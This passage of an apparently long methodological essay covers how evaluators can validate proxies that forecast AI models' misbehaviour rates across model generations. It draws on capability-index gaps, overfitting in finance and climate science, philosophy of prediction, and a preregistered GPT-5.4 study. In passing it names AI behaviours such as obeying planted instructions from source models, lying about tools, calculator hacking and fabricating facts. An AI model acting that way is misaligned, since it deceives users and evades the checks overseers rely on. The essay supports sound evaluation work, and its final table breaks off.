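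Whether a correlation counts as strong can depend on the standard used. *Predicting overall survival benefit in previously untreated, unresectable or metastatic melanoma*, a 2025 study, reported one estimate with an *R*² of 0.66, which was "excellent" under one published scheme but below IQWiG's threshold for a strong correlation. Evaluators of AI have no agreed standard, so they would need to state theirs before seeing the results.

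### Measuring the size of a transition

Counting transitions treats them all as equal steps, but companies choose version numbers for their own reasons. A better measure is the difference in capability between the two source models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method. In the version that Epoch AI uses, the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

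σ(α_b × (*C*ₘ − *D*_b))

Here *C*ₘ is the model's capability, *D*_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting all models and benchmarks together lets researchers compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

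On an early version of the index, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 136.3, both without extended reasoning. Counting this as a full transition would add a step with almost no gain in capability to the record. OpenAI's record has the same problem. The table uses Epoch AI's data from September 2026, and the last column gives the median change in the nine published rates.

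| Transition | Successor's ECI | Gap | Median change in rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | −0.4 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 3.7 | 1.3 times |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 3.2 | 1.4 times |

The first transition has no measurable gap, since the 90% interval for GPT-5.1 (148.6 to 150.8) includes GPT-5's score. The record therefore contains two transitions relevant to a claim about stronger source models.

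The record's total span is also short. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the index rose by 6.5 points, while the best available score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A model that stays in service for a year could receive text from sources 14 points stronger, more than twice the record's span. Fitting a trend in the errors doesn't solve this, because with three transitions of these sizes and a scatter of ln 1.5 around the trend, the 95% prediction interval at a gap of 14 points extends by a factor of more than a hundred million in each direction.

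However, the rates changed most at the transition where capability didn't change. These rates describe each model's own replies, which new training can alter without making a model more capable. In a direct backtest, the source model's capability probably matters more, but its training could matter too. An evaluator should report the capability gap and any known changes in training.

A general index can also fail to measure the ability that matters. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and the cybersecurity index would be more relevant to messages that might contain a working attack. Repeating the analysis with a different index is a sensible check. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that measures distances between models in ECI points, did this for two of its hypotheses, and both results kept the same direction.

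The two scores used to calculate a gap must come from the same edition of the index, because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as results come in. GPT-5.2 had 153.3 points in September 2026, but a later edition of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page gives it 155. Subtracting 155 from GPT-5.4's September score would reduce the gap between the two models from 3.2 points to 1.5.

### Where more transitions could come from

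Skipping generations gives more comparisons from the same models. Four models form three adjacent pairs but six pairs in all, and Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on conversations with GPT-5 as well as GPT-5.1. Pairs that skip a generation have wider gaps, so they can show whether errors grow with distance. But they add few independent results because they reuse the same outcomes, and four rates contain at most three independent changes. For example, the hate rate rose by a factor of 3.3 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 and then fell by a factor of 2.1 to GPT-5.2, so it had to rise by a factor of 3.3/2.1 ≈ 1.6 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2.

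Other laboratories are probably the best source of more transitions, because a direct backtest requires only source models that can write inputs for the same tasks, not private conversations. Epoch AI's September data include seven Claude Opus models from Opus 4 to Opus 5, giving six transitions that span almost 19 points. The five transitions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol bring the total to 11. But errors within one company's series may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, five transitions from each of two companies are equivalent to 10/(1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 4.5 independent ones.

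Companies also copy each other's methods. Between September 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all released models that reason at length before answering. These would count as four transitions in a track record, although much of what changed was the same each time.

Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's output, creates an even closer link. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on answers from its own R1 model. On the early version of the index, the original Llama scored 127.5, R1 scored 138.0 and the distilled Llama scored 136.4. An evaluator who treated R1 and the distilled Llama as products of two laboratories would count much of the same training twice. Even unrelated models may have learned from the same web pages, which now include a lot of AI-generated text.

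Pooling transitions from different laboratories also makes estimates less reliable if the transitions differ in kind. In *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials*, Belin, Tan and colleagues (2020) hold that researchers must validate that surrogate separately for each disease and treatment. An evaluator should therefore check whether errors look similar across laboratories before pooling them, which again requires several transitions from each laboratory.

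Many companies release a model in several sizes at once. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 scored 141.1, 145.9 and 150.0, which gives two steps, both larger than any step between successive main models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator can backtest both steps on the day of release. However, models released together usually share training data and methods, and developers often distil the small ones from the large one. These backtests therefore mostly test the effect of size, whereas a new generation may also bring new data and training methods.

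Developers can also use checkpoints, the copies they save during training. There may be hundreds, but each is nearly the same model as the one before. If the errors of neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of φ, and the correlation is multiplied by φ with each further step apart, *n* checkpoints give about as much information as *n*(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent results. With φ = 0.9, 100 checkpoints are equivalent to about five. Because the checkpoints all come from one training run, they can't show how errors vary between runs.

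No company can withdraw archived models with downloadable weights. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.3 scored 113.6, 122.6, 125.5 and 127.4. They provide three transitions at a constant size, spanning 14 points, which is as much as the frontier now gains in a year. But all four are far less capable than current source models. They can help show whether a model reacts differently to clearer or more persuasive text, but they can't write working exploits like those in the Hugging Face attack.

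### When a strong mechanism could replace transitions

A Bayesian would object that these calculations start from almost no prior knowledge. If evaluators understand why a proxy works, a few transitions may be enough to confirm that it does.

Suppose each forecast succeeds with probability 0.95 if the proposed mechanism is real and 0.5 if it isn't. Every success multiplies the odds in favour of the mechanism by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and every failure divides them by 10. Someone who starts 90% confident in the mechanism needs two successes to become 95% confident, someone who starts at 50% needs five, and someone who starts at 10% needs nine.

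The objection is correct, but a short record is enough only if the prior is already high. Two successes would raise the sceptic's confidence from 10% to only 29%, so the evaluator also needs separate evidence for the mechanism to persuade the sceptic.

The result also depends on what else could explain the successes. Suppose rates barely change, so forecasts would succeed 90% of the time even if the mechanism were wrong. Each success then multiplies the odds that the mechanism is right by only 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06, and someone who starts at 50% needs 55 successes to reach 95%. A strong mechanism shortens the record needed only if it predicts something that simpler forecasts get wrong.

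Doctors rely on mechanisms too. Buyse and colleagues accept that applying a validated surrogate to a new treatment takes a leap of faith that rests mainly on biology. But a plausible mechanism can be incomplete. The US Food and Drug Administration approved encainide and flecainide because they suppressed irregular heartbeats, and Molenberghs cites an estimate that 500,000 Americans a year took the drugs. A later trial found that anti-arrhythmic drugs tripled the death rate. Besides suppressing irregular heartbeats, the drugs affected survival in ways that this surrogate didn't capture.

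An evaluator who relies on a mechanism should state the prior and the assumed success rates before the first backtest, so that readers who find them too generous can redo the calculation with their own.

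## How choosing proxies after the fact produces a good record

Those calculations assume that the evaluator chose one proxy before looking at any results. An evaluator who already knows how later models behaved can test many proxies against that behavior and keep the one that would have predicted it best. That proxy will have a good record even if none of the candidates has any predictive skill.

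Choosing proxies after the fact can produce a good record without anyone cheating. A backtest involves many choices, most of which have several defensible options, and an evaluator who sees one option work and another fail will naturally keep the one that works.

### What an evaluator can adjust

| Choice | Ways to adjust it after seeing the outcome |
|---|---|
| Source model | Use text from the latest model, an older one or a mixture |
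| Prompts | Reword the source model's task or the tested model's standing instructions |
| Sampling | Use the last month's conversations or the last six months' |
| Filters | Drop short conversations, failed runs or outliers |
| Grader | Switch to another model, or change how bad a reply must be to count |
| Risk categories | Merge, split or leave out behaviours |
| Generations | Count a minor release as a transition, or skip it |
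| Score | Report the rank correlation, the top of the list or the typical error |

Several of these choices would change the verdict on OpenAI's deployment simulation. For GPT-5.4, leaving out calculator hacking makes the simulation's rank correlation equal to persistence's, and scoring only the eight most common behaviours makes it higher. On disallowed content, the simulation beat persistence at two of three transitions, but an evaluator who skips GPT-5.1, reasoning that it was no more capable than GPT-5, would find a tie. All three choices are easy to defend. OpenAI's team published a comparison in which its own method did not come out ahead, so there is no sign that it tuned its record this way.

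Even with just two options for each of the eight choices, an evaluator has 2⁸ = 256 versions of the proxy to pick from, and doesn't need to run them all. An evaluator who notices that calculator hacking causes most of the error, and then finds a reason to exclude it, has done one extra calculation. But if a different behaviour had caused most of the error, the same evaluator would probably have found a reason to exclude that instead.

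### The best of many worthless proxies

Suppose a proxy predicts at each transition whether a behaviour will become more or less common, and does no better than a coin toss. Its chance of being right at all of *k* transitions is 1/2ᵏ. If an evaluator tries *N* such proxies and they are independent, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

1 − (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ᴺ

For 20 proxies and three transitions, this is 1 − (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 93%.

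| Proxies tried | Chance of a perfect record over 3 transitions | Over 5 transitions | Transitions needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 3% | 5 |
| 5 | 49% | 15% | 7 |
| 20 | 93% | 47% | 9 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 96% | 11 |
| 10,000 | almost certain | almost certain | 18 |

When the chance is small, it is roughly *N*/2ᵏ, so the evaluator needs about log₂(20*N*) transitions to keep it below 5%. Each doubling of the number of proxies therefore requires one more transition. With coding agents, an evaluator can try another 10,000 proxies in an afternoon, but at OpenAI's recent pace a single transition takes about two months.

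Real proxies make overlapping predictions, which helps a little. Suppose each of the 20 follows a shared guess about 85% of the time, so that any two agree on 75% of their predictions. The chance that at least one has a perfect record then falls from 93% to 58% over three transitions and from 47% to 25% over five. The evaluator still needs eight transitions instead of nine, because a proxy can have a perfect record even when the shared guess is sometimes wrong. If the shared guess is wrong once in three transitions, there is a 90% chance that some proxy departed from it only on that transition. The chances would fall to those for a single proxy only if all 20 were copies of one another.

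Selection also inflates the records of proxies that have some skill. Suppose 20 independent proxies are each right 70% of the time, and an evaluator scores them on ten predictions. On average, the best of them will get 9.4 right. An evaluator who publishes that result will seem to have a proxy that is right 94% of the time, but on the next ten predictions it will get only 7 right on average.

All of these corrections require knowing *N*. If the evaluator doesn't report the failed attempts, a reader can't tell whether luck alone had a 3% or a 96% chance of producing five correct predictions in a row. Even an evaluator who tried only one proxy may not know the relevant *N*. If 20 laboratories each test one worthless proxy over three transitions, and only those with perfect records publish, readers will see the same kind of result as if one laboratory had tried all 20 and reported only the successes.

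### Backtests in finance

Investors have had this problem for much longer. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices, and a computer can run millions of them. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) compares searching through many backtests without reporting the search to an old fraud. A manager emails a stock market forecast to 8,000 people, telling half that the market will rise and half that it will fall. Each month, the manager writes again only to those who got the correct forecast, and splits them in half again. After three months, 1,000 people have seen three correct forecasts in a row and may be ready to hand over their savings. Similarly, an evaluator with eight proxies, one for each possible sequence of rises and falls over three transitions, would be certain to find one with a perfect record.

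Bailey and colleagues worked out how long a backtest must be to offset a given amount of searching. They measure performance by the *Sharpe ratio*, which is a strategy's average yearly return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of its yearly returns. Over *y* years, the measured ratio of a worthless strategy varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. Recording returns daily instead of monthly doesn't reduce this spread, just as more conversations don't make up for a lack of transitions. If an investor tries *N* independent worthless strategies, the best one will have an expected Sharpe ratio of about *E*/√*y*, where

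*E* ≈ (1 − γ) *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ *Z*⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*))

Here *Z*⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, *e* is about 2.718 and γ is about 0.577. To keep the expected best ratio at or below *S*, the investor needs at least (*E*/*S*)² years of data, which Bailey and colleagues call the *minimum backtest length*. If *S* is 1, the investor can try at most 45 strategies on five years of data, and at most seven on two years. A backtest that falls short of this minimum is very weak evidence, and one that meets it may still be unsound.

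The same formula applies to a proxy's lead over persistence, with transitions in place of years. For 20 proxies, *E* is about 1.9, so after three transitions the best of 20 worthless proxies will lead persistence by an average of 1.9/√3 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations. Reducing this spurious lead to half a standard deviation would take about (1.9/0.5)² ≈ 14 transitions.

A strategy chosen for its past results tends to look much worse on new data. In *Backtest overfitting in financial markets*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2016) searched for the best monthly trading rule on randomly generated prices. The rule they found had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the prices used for the search and −0.18 on the prices that followed.

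### Why recombining the history needs a long history

An evaluator who has kept the results of every attempt can try to measure how much the search inflated the winner's record. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) gives a method for trading strategies:

1. Make a table of results with a row for each period and a column for each strategy tried.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks.
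3. Take half of the blocks and find the strategy that performed best on them.
4. Rank that strategy against all the others on the remaining blocks.
5. Repeat this for every possible way of choosing half of the blocks.

The estimated probability of overfitting is the share of splits in which the version that did best on one half of the data falls below the median on the other half. Bailey and colleagues tested 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on random prices and found one with a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. They estimated a 55% probability of overfitting, so choosing the past winner was no better than choosing at random. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the estimate fell to 13%.

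Bailey and colleagues recommend 16 blocks, which can be split in half in 12,870 ways. A useful block needs at least one transition between model generations, so a few generations provide far fewer blocks. Three transitions can't be split in half, and four can be split in only six ways. With six splits, the estimated probability of overfitting moves in steps of about 17 percentage points, which is too coarse for the 5% limit above which they suggest rejecting a result. At OpenAI's pace, 16 transitions would take about three years.

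Splitting the conversations within each transition would give more blocks, but a proxy that matched a transition by chance in one half would then match it in the other half too, so the estimate would be low even if every proxy were worthless.

The method also relies on an honest list of attempts. Leaving out failures makes the estimate too low. Adding versions that nobody expected to work also makes the winner look better, because it will easily outrank them on the other half.

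### Eleven proxies for global warming

Climate scientists have found many proxies with one generation of models and tested them on the next. They want to know the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, which is how much the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Research groups submit their climate models to a shared comparison, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). In its fifth phase, CMIP5, the models' sensitivities ranged widely, from 2.1 to 4.7 °C.

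An *emergent constraint* is a relationship across many climate models that researchers use to narrow this range.

1. In each model, they measure something that people can also observe in the real climate, such as how low cloud over the ocean responds to the seasonal warming of the water. Call it *x*.
2. They plot *x* against each model's climate sensitivity *y* and fit a line, *y* = *a* + *bx*.
3. They put the observed value of *x* into the equation to estimate the sensitivity of the real planet.

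The observable quantity is a proxy for future warming, and researchers can see every model's sensitivity while they look for a good one.

In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5* (2020), Schlund, Lauer and colleagues tested 11 published constraints, most of them derived from CMIP5, on CMIP6, which did not exist when the constraints were found. The table gives the share of the variation in climate sensitivity (*R*²) that six of the constraints explained in each generation.

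| Observable quantity | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall over the south-eastern tropical Pacific | 0.33 | below 0.01 |
| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Large-scale mixing of air in the lower tropical atmosphere | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Response of tropical low-cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with the southern mid-latitudes | 0.38 | 0.18 |
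| Seasonal response of low ocean cloud to sea temperature | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Ten of the 11 constraints explained less in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and one relationship changed direction. Eight constraints were statistically significant at the 5% level in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. Their ranges for climate sensitivity widened by 51% on average.

That last figure probably overstates the loss of skill, because the models also disagreed more. Their sensitivities ran from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in CMIP6, a range nearly 50% wider than before. The fall in *R*² is better evidence of that loss. Five of the 11 results were still significant, far more than chance would produce, so Schlund and colleagues conclude that at least a few of the constraints have real skill, though much less than the original studies suggested.

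CMIP6 shows whether the fitted line still holds for new models, but not whether the estimate of the real planet's sensitivity was right, because nobody can observe that sensitivity yet. Backtests of AI don't have this limit.

### Chance relationships or changed models

An earlier test had a worse result. Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 constraints, five of which came from studies that predated CMIP5. When they calculated those five for CMIP5 models, the strong correlation disappeared for four of them.

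Two of the four show how a search can create a relationship. Researchers mapped the correlation between humidity and climate sensitivity at every latitude and height in the older CMIP3 models, then picked the two regions where it was strongest. In CMIP5, the correlation vanished from one region, and in the other it weakened and shifted towards the ground. An evaluator who tests a proxy on hundreds of prompts and keeps those that best match the later model does much the same thing.

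Caldwell and colleagues point out that a whole field can search like this without meaning to, because scientists report the strong correlations they notice but not the rest. Caldwell's group would require a convincing physical explanation instead of formal significance tests, since nobody can count those attempts. They judged only four of the 19 constraints credible on these grounds.

Their own results show that a filter can change a correlation substantially. They first used only models for which one of their calculations had an error below 15%, but later included all the models to get a larger sample. This made little difference to 17 of the constraints. But one correlation weakened from −0.63 to −0.29, and another rose from 0.05 to 0.38 and became one of the four credible constraints.

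Chance could explain the failures, but Schlund and colleagues think changes in how the models represent clouds are a likely cause. In CMIP5, the models disagreed about warming mainly because they disagreed about low clouds over subtropical oceans, and most of the constraints measure something related to those clouds. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean also contributed to the differences in warming, and a constraint based on subtropical clouds can't capture that. A proxy for misbehaviour could fail in the same way. It might predict how often models lie about their tools while most such lies come from one training flaw, then fail when a new training method introduces another.

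To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can test a constraint on unused models from the same generation, where a change between generations can't explain a poor result. The constraint based on the seasonal response of low ocean cloud had an *R*² of 0.38 on the CMIP5 models from the original study that were still available, but only 0.05 after Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models. That drop made the constraint look like a product of chance, but it then did better on CMIP6 than any other constraint. With so few models, a single test can make a constraint look better or worse than it is.

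A good explanation didn't guarantee success either. The 11 constraints in the later study included three of the four that Caldwell and colleagues found credible. Two of those three were still significant in CMIP6, as were three of the seven less credible constraints that both studies covered. One of the less credible constraints that remained significant compares cloud cover in the tropics with that in the southern mid-latitudes. Caldwell and colleagues called its logic dubious, but it has now held up in two new generations of models.

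### Later tests

Constraints on narrower quantities have a mixed record. *Emergent Constraints on the Large-Scale Atmospheric Circulation and Regional Hydroclimate* (Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues, 2021) tested three constraints on winds and rainfall in CMIP6. One, which uses the southern jet stream's present latitude to predict how far it will shift, held up and was still useful. Another, which linked El Niño's effect on Californian rain to future rainfall there, did not hold up. The third held up, but it could no longer narrow the projections by much because the newer climate models were so much better at reproducing the observable quantity. The same could happen to a safety proxy if developers trained every model to do well on it, because the models' scores would then be too similar to show which model was riskier.

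Simpson and colleagues call CMIP6 only a partial test on new data, because many of its models descend from CMIP5 models (they list 22 such pairs). Successive models from one AI company are related in a similar way, so a proxy can pass at the next transition partly because little has changed between the models.

The clearest success is in predicting snow feedback. As the planet warms, snow melts and the darker ground absorbs more sunlight, which causes further warming. The same process happens every spring, so researchers can use its strength in the present climate to predict its strength under global warming. According to *Assessing Prior Emergent Constraints on Surface Albedo Feedback in CMIP6*, the relationship is as strong in the CMIP6 climate models as in earlier generations, while the equivalent for sea ice is slightly weaker. In both cases, the proxy is a small version of the process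 researchers want to predict. By analogy, to predict how often a model will obey planted instructions from stronger source models, it should be safer to measure how often it obeys them from today's source models than to use a general safety score that happened to fit past models.

The three scientists who proposed the constraint based on variations in global temperature helped write *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024), which examines why the constraint works for CMIP5 and not CMIP6. In *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) argue that each constraint needs both a plausible physical explanation and a test on data not used to find it. Scientists are still developing new versions, including one based on observed warming in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking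 warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026).

### When tuning is legitimate

An evaluator might reply that tuning is how people improve a method. OpenAI's team learned from its first forecasts that the simulated environment was faulty and that recent conversations probably work better than old ones. It would be unreasonable to forbid the team from using either lesson.

Choosing a proxy by its past results can be informative. Suppose that one of 20 proxies predicts the direction of change correctly 95% of the time, while the other 19 guess at random. The evaluator picks at random from those with a perfect record over three transitions. The good proxy has an 86% chance of having a perfect record, and on average 2.4 of the others will have one too. The evaluator therefore has about a 32% chance of picking the good proxy, compared with 5% if they chose from all 20 at random.

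The search has helped a great deal, but the chosen proxy is still probably worthless, despite its perfect record. The evaluator now needs to test it on transitions that had no influence on the choice. If the evaluator stops changing the proxy and it then succeeds on five of them in a row, the probability that it is real rises to about 92%.

An evaluator may therefore improve a proxy at any time and in any way, but only transitions after the last change count as evidence for the new version. This can take fewer transitions than counting them all and correcting for the search. Tuning on three transitions and then passing five more takes eight in total, while correcting for the search would take nine with 20 proxies and 11 with 100. The rule also works when nobody knows how many proxies the evaluator tried, because a worthless proxy has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing five new transitions,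 however the evaluator found it. An evaluator can carry several proxies forward, but then has to correct for their number. With four finalists, it takes seven new transitions instead of five to keep the chance of a lucky perfect record below 5%.

The rule covers everything on the list of what an evaluator can adjust, including the grader, the categories and the score. Rerunning an improved proxy on old transitions is a useful check that the change hasn't broken anything, but good results there don't add to the track record.

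Some evaluators will want to change their proxy after every release, so no single version would be tested on more than one transition. They can still build a track record if they treat the tuning as part of the method. They would retune by the same routine each time, make a forecast with the retuned proxy, and count every forecast, including those from versions they have since dropped. Five successes would then be evidence for the routine and a reason to trust its next forecast, but not a reason to trust a forecast from any one version used on its own.

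## Forecasts fixed in advance, and why they count for more

If we count only the transitions after a proxy was last changed, we treat a successful forecast as better evidence than an equally good fit to known results. This isn't obviously right. Suppose two evaluators each have a proxy that gives the correct direction of change at four transitions. The first fixed the proxy beforehand and forecast each change, while the second chose it after seeing all four. If the two proxies are identical, they give the same forecast for the fifth transition, so either both evaluators will be right or both will be wrong.

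Yet most people would trust the first evaluator more. *State of the field*, a survey of the philosophical debate, considers a scientist who already has the data and pretends to have predicted them. The lie seems to weaken the evidence itself, which makes sense only if fitting known data gives less support than predicting them.

### Four correct calls, forecast or fitted

The philosopher Patrick Maher used a coin example to argue that correct predictions count for more than theories fitted to known results. One person correctly predicts 99 tosses and then predicts the hundredth. Another watches the 99 tosses, offers a theory that fits them and makes the same prediction for the hundredth. The first person is more credible, because a reliable method is a much more likely explanation than 99 lucky guesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* also gives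 Marc Lange's reply. If the 99 tosses alternated strictly between tails and heads, both people would seem about equally credible, because anyone could see the pattern. Similarly, if a rate rose at all four transitions and both evaluators expect another rise, it hardly matters which of them predicted the earlier rises.

In a 2003 paper, Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. We want to know whether the evaluator's way of choosing proxies is well aimed. If the evaluator chose a proxy because it fitted the four results, that fully explains the fit, so the fit is no evidence of good aim. If the evaluator chose without using the results, good aim becomes the better explanation. Suppose a well-aimed choice gives a proxy that is right 95% of the time, and a badly aimed choice gives one that is right half the time. Four successful forecasts then raise confidence in the aim from 50% to 93%.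 But if the evaluator would have kept searching until something fitted, a perfect fit was certain either way, and confidence stays at 50%.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting known data is a defective method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means matching the noise in the data as well as the pattern. One guard is a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

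log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − *k*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. A proxy that gives all four correct directions a probability of 1 has a first term of 0, so it scores −2 if it was fitted with two adjustable parameters and −3 if it was fitted with three. A coin toss, which has none, scores 4 × log(½) ≈ −2.8, which is worse than the two-parameter proxy but better than the three-parameter one. The formula assumes a lot of data, so this example with four results is only an illustration. When a reader can calculate such scores for both proxies, Hitchcock and Sober see no further reason to ask which evaluator forecast the results and which fitted a proxy to them. When the reader doesn't know how the evaluators built their proxies, successful forecasts are evidence that the first evaluator did not overfit.

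Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, argues that what matters is whether the theorist needed the evidence to fill in a value that the theory left open, not whether the theory or the evidence came first. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light. A physicist can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes that appear when the light passes through two slits. The fringes then support that wavelength, assuming light is a wave, but they don't support the wave theory itself. If the same wavelength also gives the right pattern for a single slit, that result supports both the wavelength and the theory.

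The correction for OpenAI's harassment forecasts has the same structure. The first two transitions set the correction factor, so they support it only assuming the bias is constant. At the third transition, the corrected forecast was nearly right. On Worrall's view this could count as real support, even though the whole calculation came after the fact. But the third result had also helped single out harassment, which stood out among nine categories partly because its three errors were similar. If a proxy has one open setting, an evaluator might need one of the four transitions to fix it, and the other three would count in full. If it has enough open settings, none of the transitions would count in full.

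In *Objectivity in Confirmation*, Votsis quotes Worrall's underlying complaint that a theorist can fit any core idea into a system with the right consequences. Those consequences alone then give no reason to prefer one idea to another.

Deborah Mayo asks how severe a test was, meaning how unlikely the hypothesis was to pass if it was false. Four correct forecasts are a fairly severe test, since a single worthless proxy has only a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. The best of 20 independent worthless proxies has a 72% chance of a perfect record, so the fitted proxy has hardly been tested.

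Mayo accepts some uses of the same data to both build and support a claim. For example, a teacher can calculate a class's mean test score from the scores themselves, and those scores could not fit the reported mean if it were false. By the same reasoning, we can be sure that 18 of OpenAI's 27 forecasts for disallowed content were too low, but not that the next ones will be too, because those 27 results could easily look like this without any lasting bias.

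Other philosophers think the advantage of prediction is an illusion. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who make successful predictions usually had reasons for their theory beforehand, and that these reasons account for its extra credibility. Somebody who adopts a theory merely because it fits the data has no such reasons. This is a fair point about proxies too, since a plausible mechanism raises the prior probability that a proxy is valid, whether or not anybody made a forecast.

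The disagreement makes little practical difference to outside readers. Most of these philosophers would accept a full account of how the evaluator built the proxy as at least a partial substitute for a forecast, but outsiders rarely get such an account. White, the exception, thinks prediction keeps some advantage even for a fully informed reader, because nobody can see exactly how reliable their own methods are. That seems right for AI, where evaluators often can't explain why a model reacts to a text as it does. None of the arguments depends on when the result was produced, so an evaluator can earn nearly full credit for forecasting an existing result, provided that result didn't influence the forecast.

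### Who knew what when the forecast was fixed

| Kind of forecast | When the team fixes it | What may have influenced it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Before the later model is in use | Early tests of the later model | Release decisions and the track record |
| Outcome-blind, after release | Before the team sees the results | General impressions of the later model | The track record |
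| Retrospective fit | After the team sees the results | The results themselves | Designing the next proxy |

A retrospective calculation can still be a fair test if the method had no settings that anyone could have tuned to the results, but readers usually have to take the evaluator's word for that.

With archived models, evaluators can collect outcome-blind forecasts much faster than companies release new models. An evaluator can fix a forecast of how GPT-5.2 will behave on text from GPT-5.4, have GPT-5.4 write the text, and score the forecast the same week. As long as nobody has run that combination before, the proxy can't have been fitted to it. The Claude Opus and GPT-5 series offer 11 transitions, and an evaluator could work through them in order, using only the earlier source models for each forecast.

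The models have to remain available, though. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users three more months with GPT-5.2 Thinking before retiring it there on 5 June 2026 (*Introducing GPT-5.4*). Outside evaluators should therefore have each source model write its inputs while they can still use it, and store the text without running the tested model on it.

The main risk is that the people who design the proxy know the later models' reputations. They may have used GPT-5.4 for months and noticed that it writes more confidently, or gives orders to other agents more often. Suppose this knowledge alone lets them predict the direction of change 75% of the time. A worthless proxy would then have a 32% chance of getting four calls in a row right, compared with 6% for coin tosses. Only a perfect record on all 11 transitions would bring that chance below 5%.

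Evaluators can limit how much their existing knowledge of a model influences their forecasts. They can write one routine that turns measurements on earlier sources into a forecast and apply it unchanged to every transition. They can also forecast rates, since they might infer from a model's reputation that a behaviour became more common, but are unlikely to learn from it that the behaviour rose from 40 to 160 cases in 10,000.

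### The GPT-5.4 registration

Researchers *preregister* a study by filing their predictions and planned analysis in a dated public archive before they see the results. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 on the Open Science Framework, and their account shows how hard it is to keep a forecast fixed.

The team dates the first registration to 6 March 2026 and says it preceded the model's release. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March, and the measurement period, which was to begin seven days after release, began on 12 March. The registration therefore seems to have come a day after release, unless time zones explain the difference. Either way, it came before any of the conversations that the team used to score the forecasts.

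On 20 April, after the measurement period had ended, the team replaced its forecasts with new ones from a more realistic simulation. It kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses, score and statistical tests. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The team then found two mistakes in the comparison forecasts. One was a programming error in the rates estimated from Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's hard-prompt test, and correcting it made that forecast stronger. The other was a copying error in the persistence baseline. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

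The table gives the *p*-values at each stage. A low value is evidence that the simulation is the better forecaster.

| Stage | Against persistence | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The copying error accounts for the whole change from 0.20 to 0.66. GPT-5.4's real rate of fabricated facts was 322.3, so the simulation's forecast of 127.2 was closer than 74 but much further off than 267.7. One wrong number in one of 20 categories made the simulation's average score look better than persistence's when it was worse.

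The comparison with Challenging Prompts covers nine categories, so there are 512 ways to flip the signs of the differences. In the April version, three of these combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did. After the correction, 24 did. With 26, the result would no longer have been significant at the 5% level.

Williams and colleagues say this final result should not be called confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05, because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The comparison with persistence did not support their hypothesis at any stage. Both corrections made their method look worse, so there is little reason to suspect they were seeking a better result. Still, readers can't know whether the team would have checked the same numbers as carefully if the first results had been disappointing.

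The corrections changed only the rival forecasts. The simulation's own forecasts stayed as they were on 20 April, so they are still outcome-blind. When OpenAI announced the study in June, it described the forecasts as pre-registered and did not mention the amendment, which Williams and colleagues explain in the paper.

OpenAI had also published estimates for 11 categories in the system card. Five of them appear here beside the April forecasts, per 100,000 replies.

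| Behaviour | System card, 5 March | Forecast of 20 April | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
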